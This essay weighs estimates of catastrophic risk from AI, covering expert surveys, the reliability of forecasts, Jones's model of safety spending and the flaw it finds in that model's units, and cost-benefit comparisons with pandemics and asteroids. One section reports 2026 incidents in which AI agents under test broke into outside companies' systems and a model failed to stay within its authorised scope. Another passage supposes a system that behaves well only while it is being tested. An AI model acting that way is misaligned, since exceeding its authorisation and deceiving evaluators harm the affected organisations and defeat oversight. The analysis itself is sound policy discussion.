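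The closest thing to an estimate of the risk of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. If AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the median was 10%. These figures only approximate the risk from superintelligence, because AI that equals the best humans is not yet superintelligent, and a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity without destroying humanity's prospects. But the experts thought that the danger depends on how fast AI improves, and optimists and pessimists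 alike explained that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

The word "catastrophe" can also refer to much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. This is less alarming than it sounds next to the other surveys, because a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to qualify. When the experts assumed that people would take pragmatic precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%. This suggests that they expect precautions to work, though some of the reductions could have been small, such as from 11% to 9%.

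Some people who work on AI safety give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* collects several of their personal estimates of the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, put it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people know the technology well, but they are not a representative sample, and people with frightening estimates have more reason to announce them.

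### What divides the sceptics from the worried

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven concerned about it to find out why they disagreed. Lohn (2026) reports in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that the sceptics estimated a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the concerned group estimated 25%.

The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly. Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics doubted were much use. Neither disagreement is specific to AI, and a new result from an AI laboratory would not settle either.

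They may have disagreed more about timing than about what will eventually happen. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Such a sceptic might put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 very low because they expect AI to develop slowly, while accepting that the risk would be substantial if superintelligence arrived. Evidence of faster progress should then raise their estimate for 2100 a lot.

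### The case against using the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these numbers has a basis that a government could defend to people who disagree. They don't object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events, and are happy for companies and academics to do it. But they think a government owes an explanation to the people it restricts, and that no forecaster of AI catastrophe can supply one.

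Forecasters usually start from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. For an AI catastrophe, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely humans are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused would not help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current AI, not the future technology people are worried about.

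A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use these to estimate how often large ones occur. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. There is no comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop.

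That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people might reasonably trust if the forecaster had often been right before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts necessarily have no track record of predicting AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record on other questions would not help, because a forecaster could have an excellent record while exaggerating every tiny risk. They compare two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. On a wide mixture of events, their records would look almost identical. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart using one standard scoring rule, and a trillion using another.

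They suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about existential risk. One common scoring rule also gives forecasters an infinite penalty if an event they called impossible happens, which encourages those who are unsure to report the upper end of their range. The estimates can also mislead people who use them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%.

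The problem described in the calculation about the two forecasters also affects low estimates. Suppose the true risk of extinction is 5% and a forecaster says it is one in a million. There is a 95% chance that humanity survives and the forecaster appears to have been right, and a 5% chance that nobody is left to check. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of extinction risk are accurate, whether those estimates are tiny or large.

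### Why an unreliable estimate is not zero

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help on balance even if the risk turns out to be negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that this claim about restrictions is itself a confident claim about an unprecedented event. If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies must help if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

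*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough estimates by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers led by Roger Boisjoly had warned against launching, although they had no large statistical trials to support them. The paper argues that risk managers routinely have to use probabilities that are imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgements. When doing nothing is one of the options, refusing to estimate the risk doesn't avoid the decision. This seems right, though the *Challenger* engineers could examine a real shuttle, which isn't possible with a superintelligence. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, also replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. Her *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) maintains that probabilities for long-run, unique or rare events can be useful for policy.

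Lohn thinks a single number hides how much the forecaster doesn't know. He imagines a die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Judging by the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star might be a third, but it could be anything from one in six to four in six, depending on the hidden sides. He argues that most of the sides are hidden for AI catastrophe.

Lohn would have experts give separate figures for the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and their ignorance, with the three adding up to one. The probability of catastrophe is the first figure divided by the sum of the first two. Suppose a sceptic gives 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and a worried expert gives 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. Their probabilities are 0.1% and 25%, even though they agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe. Their probabilities differ because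 the sceptic sees far more evidence that things will be fine. Nobody has asked the two groups in the institute's study for such figures, so this is only a possible explanation of their disagreement. But it shows why ignorance is a poor argument for ignoring the risk. Lohn expects that admitting how little we know could make catastrophe look alarmingly plausible and lead to more aggressive policy.

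These estimates are also hard to use because, as another reader argued in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecast of AI catastrophe already includes some guess about what people will do to prevent it. If everyone were certain that astronomers would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they would put the risk of extinction from asteroids close to zero, but someone would still need to deflect them. Similarly, a 1% estimate of AI catastrophe might mean that the technology is fairly safe, or that it is very dangerous and people will work hard to control it. Anyone who wants to know what preparation would achieve needs one estimate with the preparation and one without.

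### How low can a careful estimate be?

Even if there seem to be good arguments that the risk is negligible, a very low estimate is hard to justify, as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains. If a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's reasoning is sound. The chance of a mistake in that reasoning is usually much greater than one in a billion.

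They suppose that the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then:

(0.999 × 1 in a billion) + (0.001 × 0.001)
≈ 1 in a million

This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Serious mistakes are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out an important reaction. A safety analysis for a particle accelerator in the United States put the chance of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year of operation, but its argument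 had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did find a flaw five years after the accelerator started running, although their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

The same reasoning applies to Vasco Grilo's estimate of a one in ten million chance that humanity goes extinct in the next ten years. Suppose there is a 2% chance that his reasoning is badly wrong, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The overall probability becomes about one in 50,000, or 200 times his figure. These inputs are illustrative, but for the overall probability to stay near one in ten million, he would have to be almost certain that he hasn't made a mistake, or almost certain that the risk is tiny even if he has.

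Moderate estimates change much less. If the superforecasters' 0.38% has a 10% chance of resting on a mistake, and the true figure in that case is the AI experts' 3%, the combined estimate is 0.64%. The possibility of a mistake also counts against confidence in very high estimates. If someone's argument implies a 99% chance of doom, but they think the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed and would estimate 5% without it, their combined estimate should be about 80%.

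According to Ord and colleagues, this argument gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. They say there is no plausible way for this to happen, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out. With AI, people have described how a catastrophe might happen, so the risks of building it and not building it don't automatically cancel. But the argument doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is if the case for safety fails. It makes an estimate of one in a billion very hard to defend, without showing that the true probability is as high as 1%.

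### Have forecasters been good at predicting AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who does rely on these estimates should prefer those of forecasting experts to those of AI experts, because trained forecasters have tended to do better than specialists. This advice now looks weaker for forecasts of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had achieved gold-medal scores.

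A single miss doesn't prove much, since events with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 cases. But it should shift some trust towards people who expected faster progress, because someone who had given the medal a 20% chance assigned almost nine times as much probability to what happened. The institute's more recent panel has also tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks, so the errors seem to be mostly in one direction.

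The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk covered both the chance of very capable AI and the danger if it comes. If they expected AI to improve too slowly, their estimate of the total risk was probably too low as well. We can't tell from the record whether they were wrong about the danger if such AI comes. An AI that solves olympiad problems may be no closer to wanting or being able to disempower humanity, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that performance on exams doesn't even show whether AI can replace workers. Superforecasters do take the dangers of AI seriously. In the 2026 survey, they gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62%.

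### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give their own view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expect its effects to spread over decades. Their category of "normal" technologies includes ones as important as electricity and the internet.

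"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing better AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use them. The first can happen quickly, but the others depend on how fast organisations can change. Factory owners saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until they had redesigned their factories around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developers' tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, and such failures make people cautious about using AI for important decisions. The paper argues that an AI that took its instructions dangerously literally would fail in less important jobs long before anyone gave it power over important ones.

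Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions on a disastrous scale, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had an estimated 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations resolved the uncertainty. It's a good example, but it supports investigating the risk, since the possibility that the 2% would turn out to be zero was no reason to stop watching the asteroid. They agree to some extent, since they make reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy.

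Narayanan and Kapoor's other main aim is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says governments could, for example, help hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix weaknesses in their software, and require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These defences would help whether or not attackers use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which means restricting who can have powerful AI. Openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so they think restrictions would gain little time and would have to become steadily more intrusive. A later guide on AI as Normal Technology adds that institutions should learn to react to unforeseen effects, because relying on prediction makes people feel safer than they are.

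Much of this is worth doing whatever one thinks about superintelligence. But the argument for preparing depends on less likely outcomes, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. Someone can agree that AI will most likely be a normal technology and still think there is a 5% chance that it won't be. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that some measures suited to normal AI, such as encouraging open models to prevent a concentration of power, could risk releasing an uncontrollable superintelligence. Deciding whether to adopt such measures requires some view of how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be, even if nobody writes the numbers down.

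Slow adoption also protects less against misuse and accidents than against sudden unemployment. The later essay concedes that an attacker can use AI to cause harm before organisations adopt it. An AI system that escapes from a test could also cause harm before then.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

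These incidents show that capable AI systems can pursue a goal in ways their developers didn't authorise, including outside the setting meant to contain them. They resemble Karnofsky's example of a system that tampers with its own reward, although on a much smaller scale. They also count against the idea that the danger comes almost entirely from deploying AI in the economy, since these systems did damage while companies were still testing them.

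The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic. The systems were not superintelligent, the companies managed to stop them, and trying to understand a scoring system is very different from trying to disempower humanity. The incidents should raise someone's estimate of the risk more if they would have been surprising in a world where superintelligence was going to be safe. Suppose someone initially put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if superintelligence arrives. They also thought such incidents had a 90% chance of happening by now if superintelligence would be catastrophic, and a 60% chance if it wouldn't. Their estimate should rise to about 7%. If they had thought the incidents only 30% likely in the safe case, it should rise to about 14%.

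The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that companies would withdraw and redesign systems that behaved badly. It also bears on a disagreement in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, where some forecasters expected smaller incidents to prompt protective measures before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. But OpenAI could respond only to behaviour it had seen. A more capable system might recognise that it was being tested and behave well until its release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect that better AI will also help to detect it. One of the main reasons estimates of conditional risk differ is that people disagree about whether detection will keep up with deception as systems become more capable than their testers.

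## How much is it worth paying to reduce a small chance of extinction?

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide whether to require safer cars or cleaner power stations. Economists can apply the same method to extinction from AI. The calculations below count only people alive today, so they don't depend on how much future generations matter.

### A worked example

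The method uses the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Rounding to $10 million makes the arithmetic easier.

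Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives within 20 years, and a 10% chance that it kills everyone if it does. Some programme of research and regulation would remove one hundredth of the resulting risk. For 330 million Americans, the calculation is:

- Chance of extinction: 10% × 10% = 1%
- Reduction: 1% ÷ 100 = 1 in 10,000
- Expected lives saved: 330 million ÷ 10,000 = 33,000
- Value: 33,000 × $10 million = $330 billion

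Now suppose the chance of arrival is only 0.1%, with everything else unchanged. The programme saves 330 expected lives, worth $3.3 billion.

Both figures are too high, because some of today's Americans will die of other causes first, and because agencies value future benefits less than present ones. If the deaths would happen in 20 years, discounting at 3% a year reduces the $330 billion to about $183 billion, and discounting at 7% reduces it to about $85 billion. According to Shulman and Thornley, the US regulatory office has told agencies to use these two rates.

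Someone who thinks early arrival is a hundred times less likely should pay a hundredth as much for the same proportional cut in risk, which is still a substantial sum. But the cost of the research doesn't depend on how likely early arrival is. A $50 billion programme is worth funding at the higher probability but far too expensive at the lower one. A $500 million programme is worth funding at either.

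### Jones's model

In one paper, the economist Charles Jones weighed AI's economic benefits against its dangers. In a later one, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that people will develop AI anyway and tries to work out how much they should spend on making it safer. That is harder than working out what a given reduction in risk is worth.

Jones begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their economic activity, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones doesn't rely much on this comparison, and accepts that 4% may not have been the right amount. He also calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. This is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years,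 it is roughly 5% of GDP a year. But that is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending might remove only some of it.

Jones therefore built a model with a single period, which lasts ten years in the baseline case. A typical person receives an income, spends some of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, either AI kills everyone or she lives out the rest of her life. She chooses her spending, x, to maximise

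u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here c is her consumption during the period and u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from it. The chance of extinction is δ(x), V is the value of the rest of her life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Each extra dollar of consumption adds less satisfaction than the one before, so the more she has given up, the more satisfaction she loses by giving up another dollar. She should keep spending on safety until another dollar spent on it is worth no more to her than the consumption she would lose.

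Jones assumes that the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. If x is total spending measured in years of GDP, his risk function in the baseline case is

δ(x) = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^x

Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second lowers it to 0.625%. No amount of money gets it below 0.5%. He starts by valuing a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. He reduces this to about 120 years because the person will be ten years older when the danger comes and because he discounts the future by 1% a year.

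In the baseline case, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk arrives in five years, the figure rises to 16.9% a year, and if it arrives in 20 years, the figure falls to 10.2%, since there is more time to spend the money. The baseline figure drops to 8.3% if either the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1% or a life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones. He drew the initial risk from between 0% and 2% and the share of it that spending could remove from between 0% and 100%. He also varied the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33% of them, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

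### Ten years of costs

The baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's own starting point. He values removing a 1% risk at $100,000 per person, or about 1.2 years of GDP. Yet the baseline result is to spend 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or about 1.6 years of GDP, to remove only a third of that risk. That is more than the value he places on removing all of it.

*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a conference discussion by the economist Danial Lashkari, restates the baseline as 16% of $86,000 per person, or nearly $14,000 a year. Lashkari doesn't add up the years, but the total over ten years is almost $140,000. In return, each person's chance of being killed falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

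The problem comes from inconsistent units in the March 2025 draft. Jones measures spending as a share of the whole period's income, so one year's GDP counts as a tenth of a ten-year period. But he measures the value of life in single years of consumption. A life worth 120 years of consumption is worth only 12 ten-year periods of it, so using 120 makes survival look ten times as valuable as it should, compared with what people give up for it.

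The same thing happens at the other time horizons. The first three columns of the table below come from Jones's results. The last two are a check on those results and, like his model, treat GDP and consumption as equal.

| Years until the risk falls due | Share of GDP spent each year | Risk removed (percentage points) | Total cost in years of GDP | Value of the reduction in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
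| 5 | 16.9% | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 15.8% | 0.33 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.2% | 0.38 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Jones also offers a shortcut that makes the mismatch easy to see. He calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of a year's GDP, then subtracts 20 percentage points because spending isn't perfectly effective. He reads the remaining 40% as the share of GDP to spend each year, although he warns that the approximation fails for numbers this large. But 60% of one year's GDP is only 6% a year when spread over ten years. Subtracting 20 points from that gives a negative number, so by this shortcut the best amount to spend is zero.

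Solving the full model with matching units gives the same answer. The first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and every later dollar buys less. Spending would become worthwhile only if the initial risk were about 2.4%, rather than 1%. A rough recalculation of the simulations, using Jones's ranges, suggests that spending nothing would be best in about five out of six of them, rather than one in three.

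This correction matters much less to people who think the risk is high. With a ten-year period, it is equivalent to dividing the initial risk by ten, so each of Jones's answers is right for a risk ten times as large. A 5% risk would still justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk would justify 15.8%. Jones cites the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers' median estimate was at least 5%. But his model covers only the next decade, while the survey's questions either covered the next 100 years or set no deadline. Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, could accept the 15.8% figure if he also accepted Jones's assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk.

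Jones does not appear to have corrected the calculation. In his August 2025 slides, he uses the same inputs and shortcut and reports the same simulation results. The University of Chicago Press published the paper later that year as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Jones still concludes in the abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, but the abstract doesn't give enough detail to show whether he changed the accounting. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school in January, reported the same average of slightly more than 8% of GDP, with zero in about a third of the simulations. Jones told the school that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His baseline case doesn't establish this, though it may well be true.

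### What the first dollars buy

In Jones's model, each dollar spent prevents less expected loss than the one before, so spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss.

Let L be the expected loss that spending could prevent, and k the value in dollars of what the first dollar prevents. If each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever removable risk is left, as in Jones's risk function, and k is greater than 1, the best total to spend is

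L × ln(k) ÷ k

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the first dollar prevents $2 of loss, the best total is about 35% of L. If it prevents $10 of loss, the best total is 23%, and if it prevents $100, only 5%. The share falls because very effective spending removes most of the danger early, leaving less for later dollars to do. The formula ignores the growing pain of giving up consumption, which would lower these figures further if the sums were large.

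The amount worth spending never exceeds about 37% of the removable loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb that sets the same limit for spending on information security under broad assumptions. If the limit is applied to Jones's baseline, where the removable loss is worth 0.6 years of GDP, total spending should never exceed about 0.22 years of GDP, or 2.2% of GDP a year for ten years. The right amount could be anywhere below that, including zero.

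L and k both depend on the probability of catastrophe and the quality of the available precautions. Someone who puts the risk at only 0.1%, but thinks $10 billion of research would remove a fiftieth of it, should fund the research. By their estimates, it would save 6,600 American lives in expectation, worth $66 billion.

Jones's paper shows how much depends on this. Before presenting the full model, he does a quick calculation with a 1% risk, supposing that a 1% increase in spending would lower the risk by 0.01% of its current level, and gets 1.8% of GDP. Once the costs are counted properly, this is 1.8% of a single year's income, or about $1,000 per person. For 330 million people over ten years, that is $33 billion a year. So one calculation gives $33 billion a year and the other gives zero, though both use a 1% risk and a $10 million value of life. The main difference is that in the quick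 calculation a little spending reduces the risk a lot, because a 1% increase costs almost nothing when people are spending almost nothing.

Neither assumption rests on evidence about AI. Jones chose the figure for what spending a year's GDP would achieve, and it is hard to imagine what about $31 trillion of AI safety would consist of. Lashkari objects that the nature of the investment is unclear. With Covid-19, people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they were trying to prevent. He also points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how people develop AI, so the cost of safety may include lost benefits of AI as well as safety researchers' salaries.

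In an October 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) made the more modest claim that spending $100 billion, or about a third of 1% of US GDP, is easy to justify. At $10 million a life, the spending has to save 10,000 lives in expectation, which means lowering every American's risk by 0.003 percentage points. Under his baseline risk function, the first $100 billion would lower it by only about 0.001 points, so the claim holds only if that money is about three times as effective as the model assumes. That seems quite plausible, since a sensible government would start with the cheapest and most useful precautions, but Jones acknowledges in his slides that the simple argument leaves out effectiveness.

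More spending could also increase the risk. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of 1,000) asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys. The reader noted that many people working on AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it, and was very concerned about what a sudden $100 billion a year would do. If a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, it lowers the risk by only 0.02 points on average, a fifth of what its supporters hope for.

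### A programme with a price

Shulman and Thornley ask whether specific precautions are worth their cost. They consider AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war), they calculate a combined risk of about 17%. If that risk is constant over the century, it is about 1.85% per decade, and an American alive today has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

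Shulman and Thornley's programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. It would cost $319.6 billion over ten years, with about $300 billion for preventing pandemics, up to $10 billion for nuclear risk, and up to $10 billion for AI. They round the total up to $400 billion.

Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a global catastrophe might not kill everyone, they count only five ninths of this as a reduction in each American's risk of death. Across 330 million people, the programme would save at least 181,500 expected lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that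 the government pays all the costs at once and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

The case for this spending doesn't depend on longtermism, which Shulman and Thornley associate with a particular concern for humanity's long-term future. They calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive. Those years alone are worth about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think the usual longtermist argument is a poor basis for policy in a democracy, because it could require people today to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, which voters wouldn't accept. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it doesn't recommend precautions that cost more than people today would pay.

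Most of their assumptions are cautious, but they don't base the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk on evidence about the programme. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours that differ in everything we are unsure about, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. At 0.06 points, the programme would narrowly fail their most cautious test. With the department's main figure for the value of a life and a 3% discount rate, it would pass at only 0.025 points.

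Shulman and Thornley are also much more optimistic about spending than Jones is in his baseline. Their figure, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk for $400 billion, is about twenty times as much per dollar as the first dollars buy in his model. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, since Shulman and Thornley include dangers other than AI and propose specific projects, many of which would have other benefits. Still, a twentyfold difference is more than enough to determine whether spending is worthwhile.

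A government could accept the whole package for its pandemic work without learning whether the AI part was worth funding. Under the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on the AI part alone breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If the risk from AI is about 1% per decade, the spending has to remove roughly 1/700 of it. That seems a modest goal for a decade of research, unless fergusq is right that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. If AI risk is a hundred times lower, the research has to remove about a seventh of it, which is much harder to believe.

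### How governments treat other hazards

Governments act on some risks well below 1%. Shulman and Thornley's 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe this decade is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident, and the government regulates cars heavily. Pandemics are a better comparison, because they have happened often enough to estimate how common they are. One as bad as Covid-19 has occurred roughly once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the annual risk of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year.

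An international network of observatories issues a warning when the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth passes an explicit threshold of 1%. 2024 YR4, the asteroid in Narayanan and Kapoor's example, passed that threshold in early 2025. The economist Judith Chevalier, who wrote a published comment on Jones's paper, notes in *Existential AI risk* (2025) that the asteroid's estimated probability of impact peaked at 3% in February, and that it was big enough to destroy a city.

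This is a limited precedent for taking a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe seriously. A sensible threshold depends on what people will do when the risk passes it, and issuing a warning costs very little, so this threshold doesn't show that a 1% risk justifies an expensive response. Nor does it show that governments should ignore smaller risks. Chevalier cites estimates that the annual chance of an asteroid causing mass casualties in one region is about 1 in 20,000, and that the chance of one that might cause civilisation to collapse is about 1 in 700,000. The United States still planned to spend roughly $300 million on defending against asteroids in 2025.

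Chevalier uses asteroid spending to test whether governments value protection from extinction as highly as Jones assumes. She estimates that the US programme halved the chance of an asteroid devastating the country, saving an expected 4,000 or so American lives over ten years at a cost of $3 billion, which is a generous estimate. This is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses after adjusting for age. She stresses that the calculation is rough and that other assumptions would give a higher figure.

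Spending on asteroid defense might be low because people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, though this seems very strange if they are among the people who would die. They might also find it hard to judge tiny probabilities. The low spending isn't a sign that the public objects to asteroid defense, since Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults said NASA should not do it. The government might just not have caught up with what its citizens would pay for. Current spending is evidence of what is politically possible, but not of how much governments should spend.

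Lashkari's comparison with climate change suggests larger sums. He cites an estimate that the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on mitigating and preventing climate change. This is far below Jones's 15.8%, but two to four times the $100 billion in his October talk. Climate change is much better understood than AI risk, and people know more about how to reduce it.

Even if a precaution is worth its cost to the world, it may not be worth it to any one country. Suppose it costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the benefit to Americans is only $646 billion, so the United States shouldn't pay for it alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid. Chevalier is less hopeful that they would. The United States and Europe pay for nearly all of the world's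 asteroid defence, while other countries benefit without contributing. She expects such free-riding to be a bigger problem with AI, because a country that lets others pay for safety can also profit from developing AI faster than they do.

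## Is acting on a small chance of an extreme outcome a mistake in reasoning?

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the expected value. This is a sensible guide for hazards like car accidents, but an outcome that is valuable enough can dominate the expected value even when it is almost certain not to happen. Many philosophers think it is absurd to follow expected value in such cases, so it matters whether the argument for preparing for superintelligence relies on a tiny probability of an extreme outcome.

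### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who stops the mathematician Blaise Pascal in a dark alley, realises he has forgotten his gun, and offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds ten livres, the mugger will come back tomorrow with more. Pascal thinks there might be a one in 1,000 chance of getting ten times his money back. When the mugger promises 2,000 times as much, Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to keep such a big promise.

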